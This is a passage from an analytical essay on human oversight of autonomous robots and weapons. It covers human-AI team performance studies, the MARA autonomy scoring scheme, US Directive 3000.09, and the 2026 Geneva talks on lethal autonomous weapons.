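That claim probably no longer holds. Scharre conceded in a footnote that people might not always add value, noting that computers already played checkers perfectly. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one is usually making a mistake. The main international body for correspondence chess lets players consult programs, and almost all games at the highest level end in draws, so there is little sign that the person's contribution decides many games.

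A person can still improve on a machine that is better at calculation if the person has relevant information that the machine lacks, so the failure of this example doesn't show that people are useless to robots. A chess program has the full board position and all the rules, but a robot in a corridor has no information about the forklift driver who is on the way.

### When each side changes the other's work

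Fitts's list of the fixed strengths of people and machines leaves out the new work that dividing a job creates. An operator who hands over the driving to a robot has to supervise it, without the feel for the floor and the controls that comes from driving. Designers can't use the list to assign this supervision sensibly if they look only at the original job, because nobody had to supervise the driving when the operator was doing it.

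Coactive design, which Johnson and colleagues propose as an alternative to levels of autonomy, also avoids a fixed division of the work. For each step, the designer lists who could do it, how reliably, and what help the others could give. The designer then makes sure each side can see what it needs to know about the other (observability), predict what the other will do next (predictability), and influence what the other does (directability).

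For the blocked corridor, the analysis might look like this:

| Step | What the robot can do | What a person could add | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before the pallet | Stop reliably | Nothing quickly enough | A speed limit set in advance |
| Identify the obstacle | Detect an object | Recognise that a driver is about to move it | A clear live picture |
| Wait or take the detour | Compare the lengths of routes | Estimate when the corridor will be clear | A display of the planned route, and a "wait" command |
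| Enter the closed area | Find a route through it | The manager can decide whether to allow it | A way to send the question to the manager |

A designer who gave route planning to the robot because it calculates faster might leave out the "wait" command. The operator would then have no way to make the robot wait, even when they knew it should.

Coactive design also has drawbacks, since every opportunity to help is a possible interruption. If the robot showed its plan before each of the 40 gauges and the operator spent ten seconds checking it each time, the checks would take six minutes and 40 seconds per round, longer than the robot's four calls take now. Designers can use the method to find ways for people and machines to help each other, but they need experiments to learn which ones help enough to justify the interruptions.

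### Whether teams outperform their members

The best-known evidence on how well people and AI perform together is discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

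$$g = \frac{\bar{x}_{\rm team} - \bar{x}_{\rm alone}}{s},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is an average score and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The full version includes a correction for small samples. A positive $g$ means that the team did better, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Team compared with | Average $g$ |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
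| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| People, in cases where people did better alone | +0.46 |
| AI, in cases where AI did better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average a team of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it directly.

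The same mechanism could make the inspection robot less accurate. Suppose again that it reads 32 of the 36 clearly visible gauges correctly alone, and all four hidden ones with its operator's help. If the operator also replaced the robot's other 36 readings with their own, made through the camera with 85 per cent accuracy, about 31 of those would be right. The total number of correct readings would fall from 36 to about 35, even though the robot needs the operator for the hidden gauges.

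In more than 95 per cent of the systems in these experiments, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but with only four comparisons the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.42 to +0.87. The results are therefore a strong argument against making people check every decision of a machine that is better than they are, but much weaker evidence against giving people one loop and machines another. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where teams may be most useful.

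Newer AI systems have not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Almost none of these experiments were in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

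Both analyses compare teams with whichever member scored higher in the experiment. When the two members' scores are close, the higher scorer may just have been lucky, so the comparison makes teams look slightly worse than they are. This could exaggerate small losses but probably doesn't explain a loss as large as 0.54.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to robots in corridors than either analysis. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. Each participant could help once per tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation and compared how much of the tunnel the robot explored with and without this help.

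The five experienced participants and 11 with intermediate experience improved the robot's coverage on average. The 11 novices made no significant difference. Yet among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the experienced group and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Novices also stepped in earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot time to free itself.

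In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without people. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. People could intervene only once, so anyone who had already done so could not correct this mistake. This rule may have made people look less useful than they would be in practice. The analysis also seems to treat all 108 runs as independent, although each person did four, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the published significance levels indicate.

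Trials with physical robots give some support for human-robot teams over full autonomy. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson and Williams (2022) ran 16 search-and-rescue missions lasting ten hours in total. Teams with a human operator found more objects, covered more new ground and went longer between safety-related events than robots working alone. But the teams were slower to respond to information from the robots. For 70 per cent of the mission time, the operators directed robots that were already driving themselves.

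Operators can also benefit from choosing when to drive. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) describes two experiments inspired by disaster response, one in simulation and one with a real robot. People navigated better when they could switch between levels of autonomy than when they had to steer throughout. Together, these results suggest that people can contribute in the operation loop, especially if they have experience and don't have to drive all the time.

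### Losing track while watching

A person who is expected to take over must know what is going on. Researchers call this situation awareness, which means noticing what is there, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People tend to lose it when a machine does the work and they only watch, a problem known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris asked people to make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer. When the computer's help failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without it. They had noticed much the same information but understood it less well. The loss was smaller when the computer had given only partial help. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the change from working on a problem to passively monitoring it.

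Onnasch and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2014 when they combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Jamieson and Skraaning's concern about artificial tasks also applies here, since results from short experiments may not carry over to a control room whose staff have years of experience.

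If they do carry over, the inspection robot's operator would probably stay more alert if the robot offered several camera positions than if it always chose one itself. That would not be worthwhile for easy gauges, because the operator would have to make many unnecessary choices to be ready for a rare failure.

Military experience shows that a right to veto a system's decisions may give operators little control. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators were formally on the loop, but they had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision to fire, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they had not had enough training.

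Better displays may help keep people in the loop. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, asked 18 people to monitor a simulated car or drone that moved by itself for about ten seconds before up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants used camera pictures, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both. They reported less awareness and more workload with the drone, where hazards could also come from above or below. The vest increased their reported awareness without adding to their workload, even when the screens were off.

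The vest may have helped because it showed people directly where the hazards were, rather than because it used touch. People with only the cameras had to find the hazards in four pictures. The participants also rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that such ratings reflect confidence more than accurate knowledge. Ten quiet seconds are also a poor test of the boredom of a long shift.

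### Choosing which loops people occupy

The case for keeping a person in the control loop is weak when the machine is reliable and must react within a fraction of a second. People can set its limits beforehand, repair it afterwards and keep an emergency stop, but the stop only protects against dangers that develop slowly enough for someone to notice and respond.

In the operation loop, a person is useful for particular problems. The operator should know something the robot doesn't, or be better at that part of the task, and have enough time to understand the situation. Most participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues, particularly the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. But requests only work if the robot can detect that it is in trouble. In the tunnel where the robot chose the wrong way near the end, it was still moving and might not have asked.

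A plant could deal with this by letting the robot ask an operator about gauges it can't see, and having the operator check a random sample of the others. If the robot misread four of the 36 visible gauges, checking nine at random would find at least one mistake about 70 per cent of the time. The operator would have far less to check and would still get regular practice at reading the gauges.

People are needed in the mission loop for a different reason, which is that somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what the work is for, even if a machine is better at predicting what each plan would achieve. For armed forces, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", because military commanders already delegate decisions to subordinates without controlling everything they do. The change would be a mistake if it allowed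 commanders to give vague orders and then pay no attention, especially since they have legal duties that they can't hand to a machine.

People can become overloaded even in the mission loop. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies by the US defence research agency DARPA in which one person managed to supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but their workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. *GURU* recommends that people set the mission's aims and limits, authorise actions and deal with exceptions, while the aircraft coordinate their own movements. In experiments where operators gave tasks to a group of drones instead of directing each one, doubling the number of tasks increased workload by only about half.

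Finally, the person needs a real choice. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit display for a fighter pilot who manages several drones. In its example, the drones are about to attack an airfield when an unexpected missile system appears near the runway. The software proposes two new plans, and the pilot compares them and chooses one. The researchers based the design on work with fighter pilots but have yet to evaluate it.

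The display shows an overall success rate for each plan, with separate figures for objectives and risk underneath. One illustration shows 60 per cent for meeting the objectives, 80 per cent for risk and 40 per cent overall. These figures fit an average of 60 and 20, where 20 is 100 minus the risk. If the software calculates the overall rate this way, it gives equal weight to the objectives and the safety of the aircraft.

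Suppose plan A scores 90 per cent for objectives and 90 per cent for risk, while plan B scores 60 and 30. If safety is 100 per cent minus risk and counts as much as the objectives, A gets 50 per cent overall and B gets 65. If the objectives count three times as much as safety, A gets 70 and B gets 62.5. The pilot can still weigh the objective and risk scores separately, but a pilot who just picked the plan with the highest overall score would leave the most important decision in the mission loop to whoever set the weights.

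## Limits on autonomous weapons: a numerical threshold or a commander's judgement

Governments that want to limit autonomous weapons could agree a treaty that forbids any weapon with an overall autonomy score above a fixed figure. Inspectors could then check compliance with simple arithmetic. Alternatively, governments could leave weapons unscored and make particular people control them and answer for what they do. A group of German researchers has worked out an overall score, while the US armed forces have relied on the judgement of commanders and operators since 2012.

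### Scoring a weapon out of 170

By 2015, diplomats in Geneva had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a year without agreeing on which weapons the term covered. *First Steps towards a Multidimensional Autonomy Risk Assessment (MARA) in Weapons Systems* (Dickow, Dahlmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed scoring each weapon's "risk", which combines how little control people keep over the weapon with how much military power it has.

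An assessor rates each characteristic of the weapon from 1 to 10. Higher numbers mean more risk, so a weapon that nobody controls gets 10 for human control. The paper's summary promises fifteen characteristics, but the formula uses fourteen. (A footnote suggests another, the hours spent testing the software, as a possible addition.)

The table lists the fourteen with their values for Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1990s. Soldiers launch it from a truck or ship, and it circles until it detects a radar, then crashes into the radar with a 32-kilogram warhead.

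| Group | Characteristics | Harpy's values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Range, endurance, speed | 5, 3, 5 | 13 |
| Armament | Weapon range, kill radius, number of shots | 5, 5, 1 | 11 |
| Human relevance | Lack of human control | 9 | 9 |
| Information processing | Sensor coverage, kinds of sensor, navigation, telling targets apart | 4, 2, 3, 3 | 12 |
| Exposure to hacking | Reach of the radio link, spread of its signal, weakness of encryption | 7, 8, 5 | 20 |

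The formula counts the three characteristics most closely related to autonomy more than once:

$$M = S + n(H + E + T),$$

where $S$ is the sum of all fourteen values, $H$ is the lack of human control, $E$ is the ability to navigate and deal with the surroundings, $T$ is the ability to tell targets apart, and $n$ is a weighting factor. Dickow and colleagues set $n$ at 1, so these three count double and the highest possible score is $140 + 30 = 170$. Harpy gets

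$$M = 65 + (9 + 3 + 3) = 80,$$

or 47 per cent of the maximum.

The paper suggests a closer look at any weapon that reaches 50 per cent, to see whether it needs regulation. It calls this threshold "as simple as it is arbitrary" and leaves the final figure to politicians. It gives the threshold as 90, but half of 170 is 85.

The next table gives the results for nine systems, two of which also appear as swarms. The last two columns separate the three characteristics that count double from the other eleven.

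| System | Score | Share of maximum | Three autonomy values (of 30) | Other eleven (of 110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLASS, an imagined jet drone for aircraft carriers | 107 | 63% | 20 | 67 |
| Swarm of imagined robot insects | 101 | 59% | 25 | 51 |
| One robot insect | 90 | 53% | 23 | 44 |
| Eurofighter, a fighter jet with a pilot | 83 | 49% | 7 | 69 |
| Swarm of armed boats | 81 | 48% | 17 | 47 |
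| Harpy | 80 | 47% | 15 | 50 |
| Reaper drone | 72 | 42% | 7 | 58 |
| Guardium, an Israeli patrol vehicle | 70 | 41% | 10 | 50 |
| One armed boat | 66 | 39% | 11 | 44 |
| Phalanx gun | 61 | 36% | 13 | 35 |
| Anti-personnel landmine | 42 | 25% | 12 | 18 |

Only the imagined jet drone and the poisonous robot insects, alone or in a swarm, passed the threshold, and nobody had built any of them. Dickow and colleagues took this as a sign that 50 per cent was a plausible starting point, since most people agreed that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. But they also quote the US definition of such a weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Harpy seems to fit that definition, and armed forces had been using it for years. If it does fit, the lack of existing weapons above the threshold does not support setting it at 50 per cent.

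### What else goes into the score

The Eurofighter has a pilot on board and still outscores Harpy, which finds its own target. The jet, which Dickow and colleagues included only as a test case, ranks fourth because it is fast and well armed, has good sensors and communicates by satellite. It gets only 7 of the 30 points for autonomy, the same as the remotely piloted Reaper. These values don't support Dickow and colleagues' explanation that the jet's high score reflects the many autonomous functions in modern piloted aircraft.

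Firepower is a reasonable concern, and a treaty might well set stricter limits on a bomber than on a machine gun. But when firepower and autonomy are added into one score, a reader who sees only "49 per cent" can't tell whether the machine is powerful or unsupervised. Alwardt, who co-wrote the MARA paper, kept the two scales separate in his later scheme with Krüger.

The choice of $n$ determines which machines cross the threshold. If all fourteen characteristics counted equally ($n = 0$), the Eurofighter would rise to 54 per cent and the single robot insect would drop to 48. With $n = 3$, the swarm of boats would reach exactly 50 per cent. Dickow and colleagues expect later studies to adjust $n$, but their method gives no way to determine which value is correct.

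The characteristics for hacking can lower a weapon's total when its crew loses control of it. A weapon that its crew can reach by radio is easier to hack than one with no radio, so it scores higher for exposure. If a Reaper permanently lost its link and flew on towards coordinates its crew had already entered, its value for lack of human control would rise from 2 to 10, which would add 16 points because that value counts double. If it then got zeros for exposure, as the landmine does in the paper, it would lose 19 points. Its total would fall from 72 to 69, even though nobody could stop it any more. Harpy would reach the threshold of 85 if its makers removed the encryption.

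The inspection robot can be scored the same way if gauges count as its targets. The assumed scores are 3 points for armament (the lowest value for each of the three characteristics), 9 for physical characteristics, 8 for lack of human control (the operator can only veto), 14 for information processing and 19 for an ordinary radio link, which add up to 53. Three of the values (8, 4 and 5) count double, which brings the total to 70, level with the armed Guardium and well above the Phalanx gun. MARA was never meant for unarmed machines, so this isn't a fair test, but it does show how little the score depends on a machine's weapons, which account for at most 30 of the 170 points.

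Many of the inputs are also estimates. Armed forces keep details of their sensors and software secret, and Dickow and colleagues warn that their figures are not precise. The Guardium's maker advertised it as "fully-autonomous", but Dickow and colleagues assumed that people still controlled its weapons closely and gave it 3 for lack of human control. An assessor who accepted the maker's claim might give it 8 instead, with 6 for navigation and 5 for telling targets apart. The score would then be 88, or 52 per cent, and the vehicle would need a closer look. A country that wanted to keep its own weapons below the threshold would have reason to choose assumptions that lower the score, and other countries could rarely check them.

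Dickow and colleagues published every value, so anyone can redo the sums and dispute a particular number. The method also works better for comparing successive generations of one kind of weapon than for ranking a jet against a landmine. From the Reaper to the imagined carrier drone, the score for lack of human control rises from 2 to 8 and the score for information processing from 14 to 27, while those for range, speed and armament hardly change. A government can use these separate scores to decide which changes to examine, without needing the total.

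Dickow himself later cast doubt on the MARA paper's assumption that autonomy comes in degrees. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), he argued at a meeting in Geneva in April 2018 that a machine has no technical continuum of autonomy and can only switch between a fully automated mode and a manual one.

Both views can be right if autonomy is switched on or off for each function rather than for the whole weapon. On MARA's scale for human control, a machine at step 5 recognises targets and leaves the rest to a person. At step 6 it also chooses the target, at step 7 it also sets priorities, and at step 8 it also attacks unless a person vetoes. Each step adds one function, so the scale counts how many functions are switched on.

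In the same talk, Dickow graded how closely people supervise a weapon. At one end of his range, they check the situation often and start each attack themselves. At the other, they have no immediate knowledge of what is happening and no immediate way to intervene. Dahlmann called that end "boxed autonomy" because people have to gather the information and set all the safeguards beforehand.

### From levels to commanders

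In July 2012, a Defense Science Board task force told the Pentagon to stop debating levels of autonomy. It proposed that designers instead decide which parts of the thinking to give to the software and which to a person, since in its view people supervise every autonomous system at some point. This division may change with rank. A drone's pilot may want the software to keep the aircraft steady, while the mission commander may want help working out what to do if the plan fails.

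The degree of autonomy may also change during the mission. The same drone could follow a fixed route on the way out, dodge a missile by itself and come under close human direction near the target. Designers then examine the five trade-offs the task force listed, including one between doing very well in expected conditions and coping with unexpected ones. A fixed route past all 40 gauges might be fastest for the inspection robot until somebody leaves a pallet in the corridor, so the plant manager might accept a slightly slower round from a robot that can change its route.

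This framework has no overall score, so it avoids the problems of averaging and weighting. But it also contains no prohibitions, so a design team could write down who decides what at every rank and in every phase and still not know whether the finished weapon was acceptable.

Four months later, the Pentagon issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, which classifies weapons by what the operator does. An autonomous weapon meets the definition quoted in the MARA paper, as Harpy seems to, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

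The central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper, "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and can vary between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and do so with care and within the laws of war, but they don't have to steer it or approve each shot.

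The directive puts this into practice through testing, training and review. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts to it. If the weapon can't complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, it must break off or request further instructions. Testers must repeat the tests if its software changes, for instance because it has learned from new data. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and both operators and commanders must learn the weapon's limits.

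Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and the armed forces need three approvals again before they can field it. Many semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, so whether a weapon needs it often depends on whether an operator has really "selected" the target. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

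The requirement about time and area is the closest the directive comes to a measurable test, since testers can count how often a weapon strays outside those limits. But the directive requires only that designers minimise failures and sets no acceptable rate. Even if a weapon stays inside its area in all 100 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, and an enemy may jam it in a way that nobody tested.

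The Pentagon appears not to have changed the directive in 2025 or early 2026, since the January 2023 version was still current in March 2026. Congress, however, has added reporting requirements. The Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, send Congress an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A law for the 2026 financial year added a requirement to notify Congress of waivers.

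The directive doesn't apply to mines, which have the least human supervision of any weapon. It also doesn't apply to software that finds targets but isn't part of a weapon. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, calls this a serious gap and describes three programs that the Army tested together in 2020. TITAN combined data from many sources, Prometheus used the data to recognise threats and work out their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched each target with a weapon.

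The directive does not cover these programs because none of them is a weapon. Software could find a target, locate it and pair it with a missile, and the missile would still count as semi-autonomous if an officer approved the target, because a person had selected it. The classification would be the same even if the approval took only two seconds.

### What a commander must know and be able to do

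A rule that depends on a commander's judgement is of little use if the commander can't predict what the weapon will do. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from a joint project of SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains why prediction is difficult. Something in the surroundings, such as a radar signal, triggers the attack, so the person who launched the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

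They conclude that the law requires users to have "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects in an attack and to be able to limit those effects. Users can meet this requirement by combining several kinds of control. They can restrict the weapon itself by limiting the types of target it attacks and where and when it operates, and by making sure it can be switched off. They can control the surroundings by using the weapon only where there are no civilians or by keeping civilians away. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

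A commander who wants to send a weapon like Harpy against an enemy's air defences would therefore need to know what else nearby, such as an airport's radar, might give off a similar signal. The commander could then confine the weapon to an area without an airport, and set it to crash harmlessly or return if it found no target within an hour or two.

Some simple mathematics shows how much these limits can achieve. Suppose that objects the weapon could mistake for a target appear at random, at an average rate of $r$ per square kilometre per hour. If the weapon searches $A$ square kilometres for $T$ hours, the chance that at least one of them appears is

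$$P = 1 - e^{-rAT}.$$

With a rate of 0.001, a two-hour search of 100 square kilometres gives a chance of 18 per cent. If the commander halves both the area and the time, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Limiting the area and time works without a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam.

The main difficulty is knowing $r$, because intelligence may be days old by the time of the attack and people in a war don't move at random. A column of civilian vehicles may come down one road in the same ten minutes because the other roads are closed. Boulanin and colleagues understandably don't turn "reasonable certainty" into a percentage, since a 5 per cent chance of hitting an abandoned truck is a very different risk from a 5 per cent chance of hitting an ambulance.

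Controlling a weapon's surroundings can bring the rate close to zero, as when a ship far out at sea switches on a gun that shoots only at incoming missiles. But the surroundings must stay controlled for as long as the weapon is active. A landmine does not meet this condition if it is still active when farmers return to the land.

Intervention is the least dependable of these controls. Dickow said in a 2018 talk that people must understand the state of the weapon and its surroundings, and must have the option to take back control at all times. The Patriot crews who had 15 seconds and confusing displays had that option, but they didn't understand the situation well enough to use it properly. For a fast weapon, a commander is probably safer relying on tight limits set in advance than on an operator's reflexes.

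The plant manager can meet the same demands much more easily, because he or she knows what a wrong reading could lead to, can keep the inspection robot out of certain areas, can make it stop after 75 minutes, and can phone the operator.

### The argument over loop language

Officials often try to reassure the public about autonomous weapons by promising to keep a "human in the loop". DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the phrase, partly because of the familiar complaint that it means little until someone specifies which loop.

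A more damaging objection is that the phrase "in the loop" sets no standard for what the person does. The US Army's C-RAM system detects incoming rockets and mortar shells and fires hundreds of rounds at them. A former operator described the human part as pressing a button to give authorisation, in a time close to the limit of human reactions. By the usual definition, both this operator and an analyst who spends a morning studying one target are in the loop.

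DiNapoli also argues that talk of humans "in the loop" draws attention to whoever was at the controls and away from the people who designed them. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and brought charges against the captain and a chief petty officer. Safety investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's mistakes more likely. The system allowed control to be transferred between stations, and the crew became confused about which station was steering.

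DiNapoli proposes replacing the loop with "meaningful human control", an older phrase from the Geneva talks, and gives it a new baseline test. Under this test, control is generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes. Designers and testers can exercise this control before anyone uses the system, operators while they use it, and supervisors by monitoring and correcting the results. If one group does less, the others must compensate. On this view, people could still have meaningful control over C-RAM in its fully automatic mode, because they set its limits and tested it thoroughly.

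This makes it easier to trace mistakes to the people who made them. In one of DiNapoli's examples, a commander sends a drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If several men in the area fitted that description, or the real target wore no hat, responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff who supplied the description.

The test is weaker as a limit on weapons. DiNapoli gives no way to tell how much extra testing makes up for a supervisor who can't intervene. Three of the four earlier definitions the article compares require that someone be able to intervene. DiNapoli drops this requirement partly because armed forces already use weapons that don't meet it, but using such weapons doesn't show that armed forces control them.

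The ICRC doubts that human control during a weapon's development and deployment can make up for little or no control when it selects targets. This doubt seems justified for a drone that roams over a town, because testers cannot know who will be in the streets when it is used. It is less convincing for C-RAM, because the incoming mortar shells it intercepts are much alike.

An examiner could at least measure how well an operator understands a weapon by describing 50 situations, asking what the weapon would do in each, and comparing the answers with a simulation. An operator who predicted only 30 correctly would have a weak claim to be in control of the weapon, even if it had many controls.

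In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose repairing the human role in the control loop rather than abandoning it. Both work at the US National Defense University but write in a personal capacity. They argue that risk grows because the people around a machine stop paying proper attention, not simply because the machine becomes more autonomous.

Annett and Giordano's table has five levels of autonomy, each with a matching duty for people. At the lowest level, software collects data and makes recommendations that people must check. One level up, it ranks the options, which begins to shape a decision before anyone has started to think about it. At the middle level, it carries out limited tasks while people supervise, and Annett and Giordano want compulsory reviews because passive monitoring isn't enough. At the top level, nobody exercises judgement at the moment of action, and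 control depends on military doctrine and earlier testing.

Annett and Giordano call their model of command SYNTHComm, short for "Synthesized Command and Control". Commanders would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission and its risk. The software would show how it reached its results and keep a log for auditors, and a person would have to step in at set points as a situation escalated. These checkpoints are the most useful part, because a rule could name them and an inspector could look for them in the log. But they don't define the thresholds that would trigger the checkpoints, and until someone does, a commander could set the thresholds so high that the checkpoints never applied.

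The model also brings back levels fourteen years after the Defense Science Board advised against them. It is less open to the usual objections to levels, since each one specifies what people should do and requires no averaging. At the top level, Annett and Giordano are close to DiNapoli, because both rely on work that people did before the weapon went into use.

Other military writers still defend keeping a person in the loop. Visser, writing for the Australian air force, argues that a person must remain the final decision-maker because deciding what matters most in a war depends on politics and circumstances as well as data. This is a good argument for keeping people in charge of the mission. Visser also values the "micro-doses of chaos" that human reactions produce, since they may create opportunities against a stronger enemy, but this conflicts with relying on a person to keep a weapon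 predictable.

One of Visser's scenarios illustrates DiNapoli's complaint. Two F-35 fighters lose contact with headquarters on their way to attack a fortified building. The pilots weigh the danger to bystanders, decide to proceed, and release their cruise missiles. Each missile then adjusts its own approach and aiming point.

Visser treats the pilots as the humans in the loop, which is correct for the decision to launch. But their control over the result depends on how far the aiming point can move and how long the missile flies. A commander applying the SIPRI and ICRC criteria would have to ask about both, while someone satisfied that there was a human in the loop might not.

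### What governments agreed in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries that regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the members gave a group of government experts until 2028 to write a text on how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how countries should put those laws into practice. The members didn't decide whether the text would be binding.

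About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". The details of the competing proposals come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

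| | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Proposal by Austria, Brazil and five others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | A text whose legal status stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The decision is a small step forward. The experts previously had to collect "elements" for a possible text, and now they have to write it. They will also recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol, but they must agree by consensus, so a single country can block that recommendation. The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and three weeks earlier one of its committees voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations, with the United States and Russia opposed.

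The elements are the best guide to what the text may contain. The experts adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026, as their chair confirms in a UN transcript, and the review conference endorsed them. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. A weapon falls outside this description if the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and the timing.

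Under the elements, countries would keep such weapons under a responsible chain of human command and set appropriate limits on the types of target and on the scale, duration and area of an operation. People should be able to switch the weapons off as far as feasible. Countries should guard against bias in data and too much trust in machines, and responsibility can't pass to a machine. These measures closely resemble the SIPRI and ICRC criteria from six years earlier.

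None of the elements contains a measurable test. 日本時事新聞 mentions no maximum area or number of hours, no required success rate and nothing like a MARA score. A commander who let a weapon search for targets across 10,000 square kilometres for a week could claim to have limited it "appropriately", and no figure in the elements would contradict the claim.

Earlier drafts were no more exact. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The experts had already struggled with it that year. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had asked which features of a situation should decide how much control people need and when. The chair had also asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selected a target. DiNapoli would answer yes to this second question,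 and the ICRC would want to know what happened after people had exercised that control.

Later changes affected who would be responsible and how binding that responsibility would be. In 2026 the chair replaced "user" with "operator" in the description of these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. In armed forces the operator is often not the person who decided to use the weapon, so the text has to rely on its reference to a chain of command to include the commander. In another UN transcript, the chair explains the removal of a much-disputed paragraph and notes that the word "shall" was unacceptable.

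Countries also read the same words differently. Turkey stated, in a UN transcript, that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. Countries would have found a text with a number harder to agree on, but also harder to reinterpret.

The ICRC complained that the experts had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law and couldn't agree on what to prohibit. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users can't predict. An inspector could often check whether a weapon complies with the first ban by looking at what its software recognises as a target. The ban on unpredictable weapons would need something like the operator's exam, with an agreed pass mark.

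A single worldwide limit on area or time would probably be a mistake. Ten hours over empty ocean may be safer than ten minutes over a city, and a limit low enough for the city would rule out uses that endanger nobody. The text could instead require commanders to write down, before each attack, their own figures for area and duration and what the weapon might mistake for a target there. Investigators could later compare these records with what happened, and a commander who had written down 10,000 square kilometres and one week would have to explain why. The experts next meet on 1 March 2027, and any of the 128 countries could block such a clause.
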